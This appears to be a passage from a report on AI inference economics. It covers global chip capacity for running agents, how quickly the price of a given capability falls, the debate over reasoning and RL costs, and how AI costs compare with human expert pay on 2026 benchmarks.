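If a model has to make 100 parallel attempts at a task, the hourly cost rises from $0.29 to $29 for Llama 3.1 405B and from $1 to $100 for GPT-4. If long contexts add another factor of ten, the costs are $290 and $1,000, well above a software engineer's pay of $50 to $100. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling despite lower token prices, because reasoning models use so many more tokens.

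### How many agents the world's chips could run

All of these costs are based on the assumption that anyone can rent a chip at the going rate. If demand grows faster than supply, rents rise, and the cost of serving a model rises in proportion. A company that owns its chips faces the same increase, because it gives up the rent somebody else would have paid to use them.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many tokens the world could produce. The estimate covers Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which numbered about 3.4 million at the end of 2025 and made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. It assumes that they all run Kimi K2.6, an open mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters, and that each user gets at least 35 tokens per second. Epoch started with calculations like Erdil's and adjusted them to fit 111 real tests from SemiAnalysis. Before the adjustment, the calculations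 overestimated performance in those tests by a factor of five on average, though by less when chips were producing many tokens. Erdil's cost estimates may be too low for similar reasons, but his model includes communication delays that Epoch's unadjusted calculations left out.

The resulting capacity was between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens per second, depending on the length of the requests, and was growing 3.4 times a year. Epoch estimated that demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second and growing about tenfold a year. It based this on the growth in tokens that Google and other providers process, and on heavy AI use by Apple's software engineers and Meta's employees, which it extrapolated to software engineers worldwide. The demand estimate is much less certain than the capacity estimate, because nobody outside the companies knows how large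 the models behind those tokens are. Still, the figures suggest that chips were already close to scarce for long requests.

Later in 2026, Jason Li estimated how many agents could run on chips produced from 2025 through 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so he converted projected memory shipments into an equivalent number of GB300s and multiplied by the number of agents each could run at once. The hardware could support 33 to 171 million agents on the most capable models. Li and Bye note that because agents can run day and night, these would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

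Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's result that one GB300 can run 57.5 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. At that rate, 1.9 billion agents would need about 33 million GB300s. On the most capable models, each chip could run roughly one to five agents. If a GB300 rented for $10 an hour, the chips for one of those agents would cost roughly $2 to $10 an hour.

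Customers may pay much more. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. That works out to between $9 and $90 for each hour those agents would work, but the ranges are too wide to measure the markup. Prices also have to cover research, training and idle chips, so even a large markup wouldn't prove that chips are scarce.

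The supply of inference capacity is growing faster than raw computing power suggests. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP per second. According to results given by Nexithon Technologies, a GB300 does only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, but Li estimates that it can do about 25 times as much agentic work. If it also cost 2.5 times as much to rent, the same work would cost a tenth as much. Communication explains part of the gain, since GB300s in linked groups of 72 have 1.9 times the capacity per chip of nearly identical chips in groups of eight.

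Li used this index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* and found that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6 times. That is still slower than tenfold growth in demand. But demand may not keep growing that fast, and Li and Bye think there could be a glut of agents if demand falls behind the supply of chips that companies are buying.

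### Why the price could stay above the cost of serving

When chips are scarce, customers bid against each other, and the price of a token depends on what the work is worth to them. Epoch AI expects the largest models to go mainly to valuable uses such as coding, while everyday users move to smaller ones.

The same could happen with the first human-level AI. Suppose each copy costs $5 an hour to run and does work worth $60 an hour. If the available chips can run 10 million copies and employers want 100 million, the developer can charge nearly $60 an hour, and employers save little by switching to AI. The developer could use copies for its own research at a chip cost of $5 an hour, but it would give up nearly $60 in sales for each hour. If demand stayed at 100 million copies and capacity kept growing 4.6 times a year, supply would catch up in about 18 months. A rival or a smaller model that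 could do the same work would bring the price down sooner.

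## How fast the price of a capability falls, and whether the first version stays expensive

In a 2025 Data Insight, Epoch AI measured how quickly new models had been bringing down the price of a given capability.

### Epoch's estimate of the yearly decline

The researchers collected prices and scores for language models on six benchmarks: GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions), MMLU (general knowledge), MATH-500 and MATH level 5 (mathematics), HumanEval (coding) and Chatbot Arena (where people compare chatbots' answers). Whenever a model beat all earlier ones on a benchmark, its score became a threshold. For each threshold, they picked out every model that met it at a lower price than any earlier model that met it. If there were at least four such models, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the price over time and used the slope to calculate the yearly decline.

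The prices are per million tokens, averaged over input and output, with input weighted three times as heavily as output. Epoch left out reasoning models because they use far more tokens per answer.

Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the benchmark and threshold, with a median of 50. When Epoch used only models from January 2024 on, the median rose to 200. For GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, these models set the lowest price:

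| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The listed price fell by a factor of about 310 in 21 months, or 27 per year. Epoch's fitted line gives about 40 per year, because it starts at $53, above GPT-4's actual price, and ends at $0.08, below Phi 4's. The decline was uneven, with the price falling 46-fold between late February and early May 2024 and hardly moving over the next seven months.

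The fastest trends cover short periods. The 900-fold yearly fall is in the price of matching GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. That price fell about 60-fold across four models, from $7.50 to $0.12, in seven months, and the yearly figure assumes that it would have kept falling at the same pace.

Epoch warned that developers may train models on benchmark questions or tailor training to the tests, and thought this had become more common since 2024. A cheap model can then match GPT-4's score without being as useful. Price per token could also overstate the fall in cost if cheaper models needed more tokens to get the same score. Epoch compared six of its trends with the cost of running the whole benchmark and found similar declines. The largest difference was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond, where the price per token fell by a factor of 400 per year and the cost of running the benchmark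 fell by a factor of 200.

### Why other estimates are lower

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated a decline of only 5 to 10 times per year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens at the time. This gives the cost of running the benchmark, so they could include reasoning models. They then fitted the equation

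log(cost) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time,

where the logit is ln(score / (1 − score)) and c measures how the cost changes over time for a given score. Their main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score.

The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 per year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, it fell by a factor of 4.7 per year. That estimate comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost may not have fallen.

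Gundlach and colleagues used open models to estimate how much of the decline came from better algorithms. Anyone can serve these models, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of the hardware. For open models, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 4.6 per year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a factor of about 3 for algorithms. They attribute the faster decline among closed models to shrinking profit margins. If the first developer of human-level AI has no rivals, it may have little reason to cut its margin, but its own costs could still fall by a factor of 4 or 5 per year.

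Gundlach and colleagues think their estimate is lower than Epoch's partly because they count tokens and include far more models. Their data also start in April 2024, after some of the largest price cuts. The start date explains only part of the difference, because the 60-fold fall at GPT-4o's level came after it. Both groups found that prices fell fastest at high levels of performance. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA scores fell 31-fold per year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range.

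Du (2026) grouped models by list price in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and found much slower declines. Input prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models, every 1.55 years for mid-range ones and every 3.59 years for flagships, which cost more than $5 per million tokens. Prices therefore fell by factors of about 1.9, 1.6 and 1.2 per year, respectively. The trend lines fit the data poorly, especially for flagships.

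These tiers don't hold capability fixed. When a company offers a flagship's abilities for $1, the new model counts as mid-range and the average flagship price stays the same. Du also reports that the cost of equivalent quality fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025, or about sixfold per year, which agrees with Gundlach and colleagues. The flagship prices mainly show that developers keep charging a lot for their best models, but rivals can quickly undercut them. OpenAI charged $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first reasoning model, in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model at $0.55 early the next year.

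### Whether longer reasoning keeps AI expensive

The cost of achieving the best available score rose even as the cost of achieving a given score fell. Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model of the day cost 3 to 18 times more each year, although they had only five to seven such models per benchmark. Each new record took a larger model or longer reasoning, which raised the cost more than falling token prices reduced it.

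Ord expects this burden to last. Since late 2024, developers have improved models largely through reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Ord argues that RL makes a model only somewhat better at a given answer length, and that most of the gain comes from the model learning to use a much longer chain of thought well. In one of his examples, the chain is about 30 times longer. RL added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, but users pay for the longer reasoning every time they use the model.

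He also estimates that developers can't easily avoid this by doing more RL. OpenAI published two charts of o1's scores on AIME. In one, using about 100 times more inference compute raised the score from around 20% to 80%. In the other, 100 times more RL compute raised it from around 33% to 66%. Because that gain is roughly half as large, matching the gain from inference would take about 10,000 times more RL compute (100 times 100). This is a far worse exchange rate than Villalobos and Atkinson estimated in 2023 for most other ways of trading training compute against inference compute.

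In Epoch AI's February 2026 reply to Ord, Jean-Stanislas Denain agreed that adding inference compute often works better than adding RL when a model can already solve a task by thinking longer. He also thought Ord might be underestimating inference, because Ord's figures mostly leave out repeated sampling. But he doubted Ord's figure of 10,000, because OpenAI's charts have only a few data points and no numbers on their compute axes, and because better training methods can change the RL slope. In one study of RL at a much smaller scale, scores rose more than twice as fast with compute under a newer method as under a standard one. Doubling the RL slope in Ord's comparison would reduce the 10,000 to 100.

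Denain's main objection was that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Developers can train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones (distillation), train models to reason more concisely, and run them on better chips. His example comes from FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost a little over three times as much, so the total cost fell by roughly a factor of 3 in eight months, which is a factor of about 5 per year.

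He estimated that the price of a capability generally falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times per year. He didn't rely on Epoch's 2025 Data Insight, because it leaves out reasoning models and is probably vulnerable to training on benchmarks. At 10 times per year, the $50,000 web interface in his example would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. At 5 times per year, it would cost $2,000 after two years.

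Denain also gave reasons why the decline might slow. Below a certain size, a model may be unable to work as a capable general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle, and they do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so the measured decline may be faster than the real one. Both problems could be worse for human-level AI than for a model that answers science questions, because a person's job involves varied and unfamiliar work.

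Denain promised a more rigorous analysis. Emberson and Roodman's later report, *The plunging price of thought*, covers the same subject, though it may not be the analysis he meant. According to Stewart's summary in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the report found that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than for any other transformative technology in history. Ord offered to answer readers' comments on his essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, but he does not appear to have published a reply to Denain.

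### How long a high launch cost lasts

Ord and Denain mostly discuss different costs. The decline of 5 to 10 times per year applies to capabilities that models already have. The first human-level AI will come at its launch cost, which is the cost per task when a model first achieves a capability. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI predicted that any existing AI capability will soon be very cheap if the trends hold. Even if that prediction is right, human-level AI could be very expensive at first.

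In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used METR's software tasks to estimate costs near the limit of what models can do. He put GPT-5's cost at about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but $120 on tasks that take two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 per hour on the longest tasks it could manage, which take a person about an hour and a half, and it failed half of them. A software engineer costs $50 to $100 an hour, so these models were much cheaper than a person on easier tasks and more expensive on the hardest ones.

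If the cost then falls at a steady rate, the time until AI is as cheap as a person is

years = ln(launch cost / human cost) / ln(yearly decline).

| Launch cost compared with human cost | Falling 3 times per year | 5 times | 10 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times higher | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1 year | 0.6 years |
| 100 times higher | 4.2 years | 2.9 years | 2 years | 1.2 years |
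| 1,000 times higher | 6.3 years | 4.3 years | 3 years | 1.8 years |

If prices fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, o3's cost would drop from $350 an hour to $50 in 10 to 15 months. A system that launches at 100 times the human cost would take two to three years to match it. A launch cost ten times higher would add only 1 to 1.4 years. The rate of decline matters more. If the price of human-level AI fell by a factor of only 1.7 per year, as it did for the lowest range of GPQA scores, the system that launched at 100 times the human cost would take almost nine years to reach parity.

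A high launch cost may also mean that the launch came early. Suppose a person does a task for $100 and somebody is willing to pay $10,000 for an AI to do it. If more inference compute can always make up for a weaker model, AI will first do the task when the cost of using it falls to $10,000. If that cost keeps falling tenfold per year, it will reach $100 two years later. It would have reached $100 on the same date if nobody had been willing to pay more, so the expensive version only lets buyers use AI for the task two years earlier.

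But more inference compute can't always make up for a weaker model. Denain points out that RL has enabled models to do some tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. A capability gained this way might cost less than hiring a person from the start.

### Costs on expert work in late 2026

AI can do some expert work in theoretical physics very cheaply. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from specialists, who would typically need about a day or less for one in their own field. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 98% of the answers right at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Even at a software engineer's pay, a day of an expert's time costs $400 to $800, so the model was more than 100 times cheaper for a problem that takes a full day. GPT-6 Astra was still new at the time, so the capability had not had years to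 get cheaper.

The problems all had definite answers, and most of them extended known results with known techniques. Chandra and colleagues note that a physicist first has to choose a good question and turn it into a calculation, and that AI agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough in the field on their own. The $3 therefore pays for one part of a physicist's job.

AI costs much more at the limit of its abilities. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models attempted 68 open mathematical conjectures, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra settled two and the other models none. Its 66 failed attempts each used the full $300, a total of nearly $20,000, so each success cost about $10,000 including the failures. It disproved another conjecture in a run that cost $405. No mathematician had settled the conjectures, so nobody can compare these costs with a human's, but $10,000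 would pay for only a few weeks of an expert's time.

Costs also vary a lot from one attempt to the next. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from start to finish, reports that runs of GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting averaged $27 and 1.7 hours, or about $16 an hour. The median run cost $15, and one run in twenty cost more than $90. These costs are per attempt, successful or not.

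A model can cost less than an expert and still not be worth its price for some tasks. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, judged that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 is already too expensive for many tasks.

For some jobs, no model that can do them well enough has been released yet. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models work that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to people. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), the October test covered six models and 11 tasks, and the two leading models scored 65% on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models, and again none met the standard for employees.

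A company could still use such a model and pay someone to correct its work. If a draft from the model costs $10 and an employee paid $75 an hour spends two hours checking and fixing it, the finished report costs $160. A tenfold drop in the model's price would save only $9. A model whose drafts didn't need correcting would be worth far more to the company, even at $100 per report.
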